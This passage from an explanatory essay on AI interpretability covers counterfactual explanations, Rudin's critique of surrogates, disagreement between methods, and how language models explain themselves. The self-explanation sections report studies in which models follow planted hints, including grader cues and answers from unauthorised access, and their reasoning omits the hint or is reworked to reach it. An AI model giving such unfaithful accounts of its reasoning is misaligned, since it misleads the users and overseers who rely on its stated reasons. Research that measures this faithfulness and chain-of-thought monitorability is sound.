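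The choice of distance strongly affects the counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network, with 941 weights, to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. When they used ordinary squared distance, some counterfactuals contained impossible earlier grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. With the adjusted distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the counterfactuals became readable. For example, one student would have had an average predicted score if their exam result had been 34.9 instead of 18.3.

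For the two black students in the example, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white, which is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students, from the same network, did not change race. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't rule out that the network depends on it.

Counterfactuals have practical limits too. The basic method treats features as independent, so it may suggest a higher income without the change of job needed to earn it. The nearest change may also be one the person can't make. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals and taking into account what the person can change. A counterfactual is also reliable only while the lender keeps the same model.

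### Rudin's argument and the replies

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that, like a surrogate, is supposed to reproduce most of the black box's behaviour.

She argues that if such an explanation were perfectly faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Since people do still need it, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues largely accept this. They write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and they aim only to be accurate for inputs close to the one being explained.

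Defenders reply that an approximation can be good enough for a stated purpose. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, define explainability as giving insights to a particular audience to meet a particular need. By that standard, a refused loan applicant who learns how to get approved has a good explanation, however much it leaves out. Defenders also argue that all science simplifies. Engineers still use Newton's law of gravity, although Einstein's theory is more accurate, because they know where Newton's law is no longer accurate enough.

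The comparison with science is of limited help, because physicists have to approximate the solar system, whereas a lender can replace its model with a simpler one. The reply is therefore most convincing where no readable model performs as well, as with images and text. This part of the argument also doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because they can be tested directly. "You would have been approved with half the debt" leaves out most of the model, but anyone with access to the model can run it and confirm that the statement is true.

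Rudin considers an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong in a tenth of cases, and people who can't tell which cases those are have no reason to trust it in any particular case, or to trust the black box. The lender can partly address this problem by running the surrogate and the original on the same applicant and discarding the explanation if their outputs differ. Ribeiro and colleagues also propose reporting how well each surrogate fits. In their tests on models simple enough for the important features to be known, LIME found over 90% of those features. This result is encouraging, but the models used at most ten features per case, and black boxes often use far more.

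Rudin's most serious objection is that an explanation could match a model's outputs but rely on different features, which checking the outputs wouldn't reveal. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found evidence for this in 24 datasets. Models with identical predictions could receive substantially different feature attributions (scores for how much each feature counted). Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but agreed much less between tree-based and linear models. Since most surrogates are linear and many black boxes are not, a surrogate may match a black box's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them.

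Rudin's main example is ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS, in which race mattered even after accounting for age and criminal history. She replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear. If risk scores drop steeply up to the age of 25 and hardly at all after that, a linear model will misestimate the effect of age. If one racial group is also younger on average, the term for race can absorb part of the error, so race would seem to affect the scores even if COMPAS never used it.

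This objection concerns how COMPAS works internally, not whether black and white defendants fare differently under it. Comparing the two groups can establish that without explaining the formula. Wachter and colleagues expect such large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do. Rudin prefers to call surrogates' output "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Under that label, ProPublica's model would describe a pattern in the scores rather than what caused them.

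Finally, Rudin argues that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much to make sense. She shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, because such maps tend to highlight edges whatever the class. Researchers usually print only the map for the correct label, which makes the method look more informative than it is. A map shows which part of the image the network uses, but not how it uses it. An explanation may also omit what a model ignores. According to Rudin, COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

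Leblanc agrees with much of this criticism but thinks readable models need explanations too. For instance, a reader can't tell from a fitted line which training examples shaped it. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four datasets that look very different on a graph but produce nearly the same line. A list of weights also doesn't show an applicant the easiest way to qualify. Leblanc argues that explanations are safer for readable models because a sceptical reader can check them against the model itself. If our two lenders published their rules, anyone could see what the pair of 0.5s had left out. This seems right and is compatible with Rudin's advice for loans and bail, but it offers little help with a model that nobody can read.

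### When methods disagree

People who use these explanation methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of the data scientists almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

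The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. For one test, they trained a neural network to predict COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about each defendant. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. On images, LIME and SHAP, which both work with patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Two gradient methods that work with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

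Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that much of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods compute different quantities. A gradient measures the effect of changing a feature slightly, while SHAP measures the effect of removing it. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and remove features in the same way before interpreting a disagreement between them. *GRANITE* (2026) also traces disagreements to how each method removes features and handles interactions between them. The loan case shows both causes. Changing the baseline moved the values from 0.5 to 0.48 or 0.32,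 and the two models differ only in how income and debts interact.

A disagreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that either is faulty. But it lets whoever supplies the explanation choose between them, and a lender facing a complaint has an interest in choosing the more flattering explanation.

### Explanations that hide a bias

A dishonest developer can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP produce innocent explanations. Both methods explain a model by running it on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The developer adds a detector for such cases. The model then discriminates when the input looks real but switches to a harmless rule when it looks artificial, so LIME or SHAP describes the harmless rule.

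Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with several models, including one that predicted reoffending. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, LIME and SHAP consistently gave explanations that looked fair, and the disguise reduced accuracy very little. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on COMPAS data and then combined the two methods. Some combinations detected the bias substantially better than either method alone.

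In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose a check that avoids artificial cases. It takes the features an explanation lists as most important, finds the real cases most similar to the one being explained on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to predict its output for this one. If the model decides by race but the explanation lists something irrelevant, the prediction will tend to be wrong. The researchers report that their check caught this kind of manipulation every time.

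That result covers one known trick, and a developer who knows about the check could look for another. The 2026 review also describes proofs that a developer can pass off an unfair model as fair, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model directly. An auditor who suspects deliberate concealment therefore needs access to the model itself.

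### Whether explanations improve decisions

Explanations can help people notice that a model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with LIME's highlighted patches. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Showing the students which parts of each photograph the classifier relied on was enough here, despite Rudin's complaint about such pictures. But the flaw was easy to see, the students knew about this type of error, and the study had no comparison group that saw meaningless explanations.

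Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, did include such a group. They recruited 796 people online and showed them explanations of pairs of models that estimated the price of Airbnb listings. In each of ten rounds, participants had to pick the model that would be more accurate in the real world. Some saw SHAP values. Others saw the weights of a readable linear model (ridge or lasso regression), and a placebo group saw random numbers drawn as the same kind of bar chart. These are the percentages of correct choices:

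| Explanation | 19 numerical features | Eight more features added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

SHAP beat the placebo by about seven percentage points overall, and most of that gain came from the version with more features. The placebo's 60.2% looks odd for an explanation that contains no information. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people went by the prediction errors also shown on the screen, which would have been right in six of the ten rounds. Compared with that 60% baseline, ridge weights made people's choices worse.

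The ridge and lasso results are also a problem for Rudin. Those explanations were perfectly faithful, since the bars showed the model's own weights, yet overall they helped no more than random numbers did. The participants were novices with an unusual task, so the experiment is weak evidence about a loan officer who uses the same short model every day. But it does suggest that faithfulness alone won't make an explanation useful.

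*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason that results vary so much. It reanalyses two earlier experiments in which an AI system helped people judge texts. All three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive writing, but the explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they contained little that people couldn't already see. The researchers suggest first testing how people do without explanations, then choosing the explanations that add the most to what they already know.

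## When a language model explains itself

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all require someone to rerun the lender's model on altered applications. If the lender used a language model, the refused applicant could ask it why and get a fluent answer within seconds. Such an answer is called a self-explanation, a language model's account of why it produced an output.

Self-explanations take three forms. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer, although it may not. A model can also justify an answer after giving it. This justification can't have caused the answer, and it may or may not correctly describe what did. Finally, a model can report on its own internal state, for instance by writing that it is unsure.

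### Why a convincing explanation proves little

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. A language model's plausible explanation is little evidence of faithfulness, because there is little reason to expect explanations that misdescribe the model to sound worse than accurate ones. Language models learn to explain by imitating the explanations in their training text, most of which people wrote about their own reasoning. They learn to compute answers as training adjusts their weights, which can produce any method that works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, point out that these are different processes. A model can therefore explain an answer as a person would, even if it reached that answer in a very different way.

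A chain of thought presents one step after another, while a transformer runs many computations at once and may reach the same answer by several routes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a single written line of reasoning will typically leave out some of this computation. (They use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably, to mean how feasible it is to get explanations that match a model's computation.) They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

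An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument for the answer. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model makes a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook reasoning and rightly accept the diagnosis. But the doctor can't tell from the explanation that the model may misdiagnose patients who resemble the training cases and have a different disease.

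### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it described the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the computation with circuit analysis, using a more readable approximation of the model, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit.

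| | The model's account | The traced circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 gives a number near 92 |
| Result | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

The model's explanation and the traced circuit nearly agree on the last digit. Like many people, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits. The two accounts differ on the rest, because the circuit never carries a 1 or adds up the tens. The explanation is behaviourally faithful, since carrying also gives 95, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness, because its steps don't match the model's.

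The researchers tested part of this by intervening on the original model. The component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active when the model was predicting the year of a journal volume in a citation. Replacing it with the component for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9" changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the component sets the last digit. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the cases that worked. The example therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own arithmetic, but not how often models do so.

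### Planted hints

To measure how often stated reasons leave out a real cause, researchers plant a cause themselves:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, usually a wrong one.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples with the options reordered so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations justified the wrong answers in detail without ever mentioning the pattern.

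In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they used six kinds of hint on two sets of exam questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In a further experiment, training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

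Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 498 questions. Hints in the text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young scored the reasoning with two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Sonnet judge | Phrase search and panel |
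|---|---|---|
| "You chose this option before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the Sonnet judge's count, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The table shows how much the rate depends on what counts as acknowledgment. Reasoning that mentions the expert and then argues for the same option on other grounds passes the phrase search but may fail with the stricter judge. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient than Anthropic's, and that the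 model may have changed. The absolute rates therefore mean little outside the set-up in which they were measured.

Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Final answers are short and must omit things, but they may be all that a refused applicant ever sees.

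Newer commercial models have the same problem. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used only questions that each model could usually answer correctly and placed a wrong answer in the metadata as a hint. They then measured how often a model gave that answer without acknowledging the hint. From this they subtracted how often it gave the same answer without the hint, because a model sometimes picks that answer by chance and then has no influence to report. The result was positive for every model, ranging from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5.

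Dhoot and colleagues also followed Olmo 3 through its training. After fine-tuning on examples, its reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in 43% of the cases where it followed one (corrected for chance). It often described the conflict openly, writing that its own calculation gave C but that it would go with the metadata's B. After the next stage, which trained it to prefer some responses over others, it followed fewer hints but did not acknowledge 57% of those it did follow. It also tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer. These results cover only one family of models, but they suggest that training can change a model's stated reasons separately from its behaviour.

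In ordinary use, influences on an answer rarely look like an answer key. For *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models signs of a user's preferences, such as political views, then asked about matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees. Among answers that matched the user's preference, they counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it would tailor the answer to the user. Every model did this less often when the preference came from a document retrieved by a tool than when the same text was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Such statements were also rarer when the model had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history. However, only 43–58% of answers matched the preference, and each question had two sides, so the preference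 may not have influenced many of the matching answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning in response to prompts that contained no planted cues. One sign is a model giving the same answer to two opposite questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and argues differently each time, the arguments probably didn't produce the answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on this test but still sometimes failed.

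### Reports about internal states

A model's reports about its internal state are hard to check because nobody normally knows what that state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoids this problem by creating the state deliberately. To find the activation pattern for "dust", Lindsey records a model's activations for the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracts the average activations for the same request about other words. Adding the difference to the model's activations in a new conversation makes the concept active, although it doesn't appear in the text. In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that researchers can inject thoughts in this way and asks whether it detects one.

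A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before writing the word for it, and identifies the thought correctly. Otherwise the model could infer the injection from its own output. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also asked unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and found that injections didn't make the model say yes more often.

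Failures were more common than successes, and some were odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful trials are evidence only that the model detected a concept and named it correctly. Claude often added that the thought felt intense or artificial, but it may have made up those details.

How well a language model reports on its internal state can depend heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected 0.3% of injected concepts by default. After they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. The information its reports gave about which of nine concepts had been injected also rose, from 0.61 bits to 1.05 (always naming the right one would give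 about 3.2). A low detection rate may therefore partly reflect a model's habit of denying that it has detected anything.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that these experiments show introspection. In Lindsey's trials, something was unusual only when someone had altered the model's activations, so a model that noticed only that something was unusual could appear to detect the alteration. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often mistook these for injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. The Claude model that Lindsey tested was not available to them. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, Gemma 3 chose the right label out of three 48% of the time, while a simple classifier that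 saw only two names from the question, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. A model could therefore succeed by reading the question, without access to its own activations.

Perhaps the model detects that something is unusual, and the injected concept then makes the matching word more likely to appear in its answer. That falls short of what Singh and colleagues mean by introspection, but the report would still depend on the internal state, which is what someone relying on a self-explanation needs. A more practical limitation is that detecting an artificial disturbance one time in five is very different from reporting why the model refused a loan.

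### Models trained to explain themselves

Developers could train models on correct explanations of their own behaviour, rather than let them learn to explain by imitating people. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used explanations from existing interpretability methods to fine-tune models to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another, and which words of the input influenced an output. After training on tens of thousands of examples, the models could describe some cases they had not seen. A model generally learned to explain itself better than another model learned to explain it, even when the other was much more capable. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack. However, the explanations used for training are only as accurate as the methods that produced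 them.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the results of experiments. One experiment used a function called randomNum, which multiplies a random fraction by a number called max, rounds down, and adds a number called min. With max = 10 and min = 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the two numbers a and b, the mistake occurred in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused it.

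They turned thousands of such results into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the model's behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Two Qwen models trained on these questions improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source. Their AUC came within 0.03 of that of Claude Opus 4.8, which answered the same questions from the transcript alone.

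To find out whether the models were using inside information, Karvonen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. For each model, the other's predictions of its behaviour were as accurate as its own. The apparent conflict with Li and colleagues' result may come from the difference in tasks. Another model can learn how a model reacts to edits from its behaviour, but it can't see the internal features that Li and colleagues' models described.

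Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. The larger Qwen model correctly attributed its answer to a planted hint 68% of the time, up from 59%, but the smaller one didn't improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations often contained confident, specific predictions that were wrong, and these misled the stronger models that relied on them.

### Putting activations into words

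Another approach doesn't rely on the model's own account. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, use two language models. The first turns an activation *h* from the model under study into an English description. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes, training makes the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* as small as possible. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

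*1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²*

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. This training rewards descriptions for carrying information about the activation, whereas ordinary training rewards explanations for resembling human ones. But the score applies to the whole description, so it doesn't show that each sentence is true.

These tools can find information that a model withholds. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models fine-tuned to keep a word secret. They described how each model's activations differed from the original model's, which revealed the secret word in most cases. A fair test also has to check that asking the model directly wouldn't reveal the same information. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*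 (2026) includes a test of whether a tool can identify the native language of an essay's writer from Qwen3-8B's activations. As a control, the researchers also asked the model directly, using 32 different wordings.

Finding a secret word is easier than explaining a decision. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools of this kind, including a natural language autoencoder, and asked it to predict which edits would change another model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. A secret word stands out because it is not in the prompt, but the names "max" and "min" are, so the tool has to show that they affected the decision.

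### How to test a self-explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Suppose a model writes that it refused a loan because the applicant's debts were too high for her income. Each step in that reasoning must be relevant, so that reversing it would affect the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasons, not on something else, such as a note in the file recommending refusal. The account must also include every important cause. The fourth condition, that the reasoning be sound, fits the idea of faithfulness less well, as they partly concede, because an accurate account of bad reasoning will itself contain bad reasoning.

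Researchers can test whether a step in a chain of thought affects the answer by editing that step. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model explained that the square root of 144 is 12 because 12 × 12 = 144. When researchers deleted that step, the model still answered 12, so it hadn't needed the step. An edit that changes the answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be reacting to how different the edited text is from anything it would write.

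Editing the input, as in a search for counterfactuals, tests whether the answer depends on the stated reasons. If the note in the file caused the refusal, removing the note should change the decision. It is harder to show that the stated reasons are complete, because each test covers only a cause that someone has thought of. Reasoning that mentions a planted hint may still omit another influence.

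None of these edits would have exposed the mistake in Claude's account of how it added, because the method it described and the one it used respond the same way when the numbers change. Someone who can only run a model can test which facts affected its answer, but needs access to its internals to check the steps that produced it.

A refused applicant usually needs to know only which facts mattered. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of investigating one behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments at about $1–2. A lender could therefore afford to test a model's stated reason before sending it to the applicant.

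## Whether the distinction survives philosophical scrutiny

Interpretability and explainability look like separate goals, because a lender can find out which facts led its model to refuse a loan without knowing how the model combined them. Some philosophers think they are one goal, understanding, which people reach to different degrees. Others think both are the wrong goals, because people who ask for them want something else, such as fair decisions.

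A lookup table is a useful test of these views. Suppose the lender's neural network uses four facts about an applicant: income in 100 bands, debts in 100 bands, zero to nine missed payments, and one of 50 postcode districts. An engineer runs the network on every combination and records the decisions in a table with 100 × 100 × 10 × 50 = 5 million rows. The table matches the network on every output. Nobody could build such a table for a language model, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even ten-token prompts would need 10⁵⁰ rows, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

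The table is interpretable in the senses used so far, since anyone can follow its procedure of finding the row and reading the answer. It also lets staff tell a refused applicant exactly which changes would have led to approval. But it doesn't show how the network computes its decisions, so the lender could explain every one of them and still not understand the network.

### Whether networks are already explainable

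Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable however complicated they become. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anything that meets the conditions of an established account of scientific explanation is an explanation.
2. Four leading accounts set no limit on how complicated an explanation may be.
3. All four apply to neural networks.
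4. So neural networks are explainable.

These are the four accounts:

| Account | What explains an event | Applied to a network |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | Facts and at least one law, from which the event follows logically | The weights, the input and the rule for choosing a class imply the output |
| Inductive-statistical | Facts and a statistical law that make the event probable | The training procedure and data make accurate outputs probable |
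| Causal-mechanical | The causal processes and interactions that led to it | Signals travel between units and combine |
| New mechanist | The entities and activities that regularly produce it | Units and layers receive, transform and pass on signals |

Erasmus and colleagues consider an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms. A deductive explanation of one rating would list every weight and every input value. Hardly anyone could follow it, but the extra premises would not make the deduction invalid. They conclude that complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person, but does not affect explainability.

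They define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to make it easier to understand. One method is to explain fewer cases. If a network has learned to output |*x*|, the size of a number without its sign, someone who cares only about positive inputs can use the simpler rule that the output equals the input. Another method is to approximate the network with a simpler model. LIME does both. Their terms differ from those used so far in that a network can be "explainable" even if no one understands the explanation, and "interpretability" includes methods that never look inside the network.

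It is hard to say whether the lookup table explains a refusal on this view. The refusal follows logically from the applicant's details and the matching row, but the deductive account also requires a law. Carl Hempel, who developed that account, did not count mere summaries of particular cases as laws, and the table is such a summary. Yet Erasmus and colleagues allow a decision tree to stand in for a network, and they describe trees so accurate that they nearly duplicate it. A tree with a separate endpoint for each of the 5 million combinations would contain the same information as the table. If a small tree explains a refusal and the table doesn't, size can't be the reason, because Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation remains an explanation however complex it is.

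The table is clearly interpretable in their sense. Staff could show the applicant only the ten rows that match her income, debts and district, and she would see how missed payments affect the decision.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that their conclusion is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever produced the output, since something always did. If an explanation has to be a true description, he thinks the conclusion is false, because nobody can give one for a complicated network. He argues that a list of weights can't serve as a law because it describes one particular network. A network's function covers combinations that nobody has tried, so it is more general than a half-finished table, but the objection seems right because Hempel's laws can't refer to particular things.

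Páez's claim that nobody can verify the weights is much weaker. He points out that many settings of the weights can predict equally well, so nobody can tell from the data alone which one a network uses. That is a problem for an outsider, but the lender's engineer can open the file and read the weights.

Páez also considers talk of causes in a network a mere analogy, because the units exchange numbers and not physical quantities. But researchers can change one of those numbers in a running network and watch the output change. Under theories that define causes by what happens when someone intervenes, that is enough to call the number a cause of the output. Páez finds these theories a more natural fit for AI than the causal accounts in the table.

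Even if Erasmus and colleagues can answer all this, their four accounts explain single events. That suits the applicant, who asks why she was refused, but not the engineer, who wants to understand the network as a whole.

### Whether an explanation must unify

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what Erasmus and colleagues say about the four accounts but adds a fifth, from Philip Kitcher. On Kitcher's account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. The patterns must be strict, so that the derivations share more than their logical form. Newton's laws explain well because the same few equations cover planets, projectiles and tides. The mammogram network covers one narrow task, and explaining its output requires a separate premise for each of a huge number of weights. Prasetya concludes that the network is not explainable in this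 sense.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, answer that an explanation that unifies less is less impressive but still an explanation. They add that unification is a standard for whole theories, and that AI research does unify to some degree, since the same training methods and network designs recur across many tasks. Such unification helps explain how networks in general come to work, but it does little to explain why a particular network refused a particular applicant.

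The lookup table unifies nothing, because it takes 5 million premises to reach 5 million conclusions. A network as small as Wachter and colleagues' would produce all the decisions from 941 numbers and one procedure. A weighted sum would need only 54 numbers, most of them for the districts. Kitcher's account can therefore show why the weights explain more than the table and less than a simple formula, which a yes-or-no test of explanation can't do.

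It also suggests that Prasetya's argument applies only in part to language models. They produce outputs on almost any subject, so their range is not narrow. They do have billions of weights, but he allows that a network might still unify if someone could derive its weights from a smaller set of principles.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability looks for a shorter description of what a network does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for such a description:

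- It must be model-level, which means that it explains the neural network itself. This excludes explanations of the larger system, such as the lender's cut-off or the software that gives a language model its tools.
- It must be ontic, which means that it refers to things that exist. This excludes convenient fictions. "The pen fell because the aether pushed it" fails because there is no aether.
- It must be causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows every step from cause to effect. This excludes correlations, purposes and general laws. "Metals expand when heated" states a law, while a mechanistic explanation describes atoms vibrating harder and moving further apart.
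- It must be falsifiable, which means that some possible result would prove it wrong. This excludes stories that fit whatever happens.

The lookup table meets three of these conditions. It concerns the network, it lists the network's actual outputs, and a single run could refute any row. But it gives no steps between the application and the decision, so it is not a causal-mechanistic explanation. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) make the related argument that much of explainable AI examines systems piece by piece and fails to show how they work as a whole. The table is an extreme example because no row, though correct, helps anyone understand the others.

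A complete record of the network's calculation for one applicant meets all four conditions, so it qualifies as a mechanistic explanation even if it doesn't help the reader understand the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that such a record always exists and amounts to a proof that the network gives that output for that input. They agree with Erasmus and colleagues up to this point, but consider the record a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

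They suggest that the length of an explanation people can understand should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. The table breaks this rule because a fifth fact with ten possible values would make it ten times as long. Shortness isn't enough, since a compressed file of the table would take up less space without helping anyone understand the network better.

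A network that predicts new cases well has probably captured some regularity in the data, because a table of memorised cases would have no row for a new one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue along these lines against the objection that a network might be little more than such a table, in which case there may be no shorter explanation to find. They adapt an argument philosophers use to defend belief in electrons, which is that it would be a miracle if theories predicted so well without being roughly true.

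This is a good reason to expect structure inside a successful network, but people may still be unable to understand that structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hope that they can "Explanatory Optimism" and offer no argument that it is true. If models depend heavily on concepts that no explanation could make clear to a person, much of the project fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the best explanation depends on the reader's existing concepts and purpose.

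### Judging explanations by what people can do

Páez would stop calling AI "explainable" and ask instead whether people understand it, judging this mainly by whether they can use it successfully. Someone who understands a system can predict what it would do if the facts were different, and perhaps repair it, improve it or game it. A simplified model can give this kind of understanding without being strictly true. On this view, interpretability and explainability are both means to a single goal, understanding, which people can reach to different degrees.

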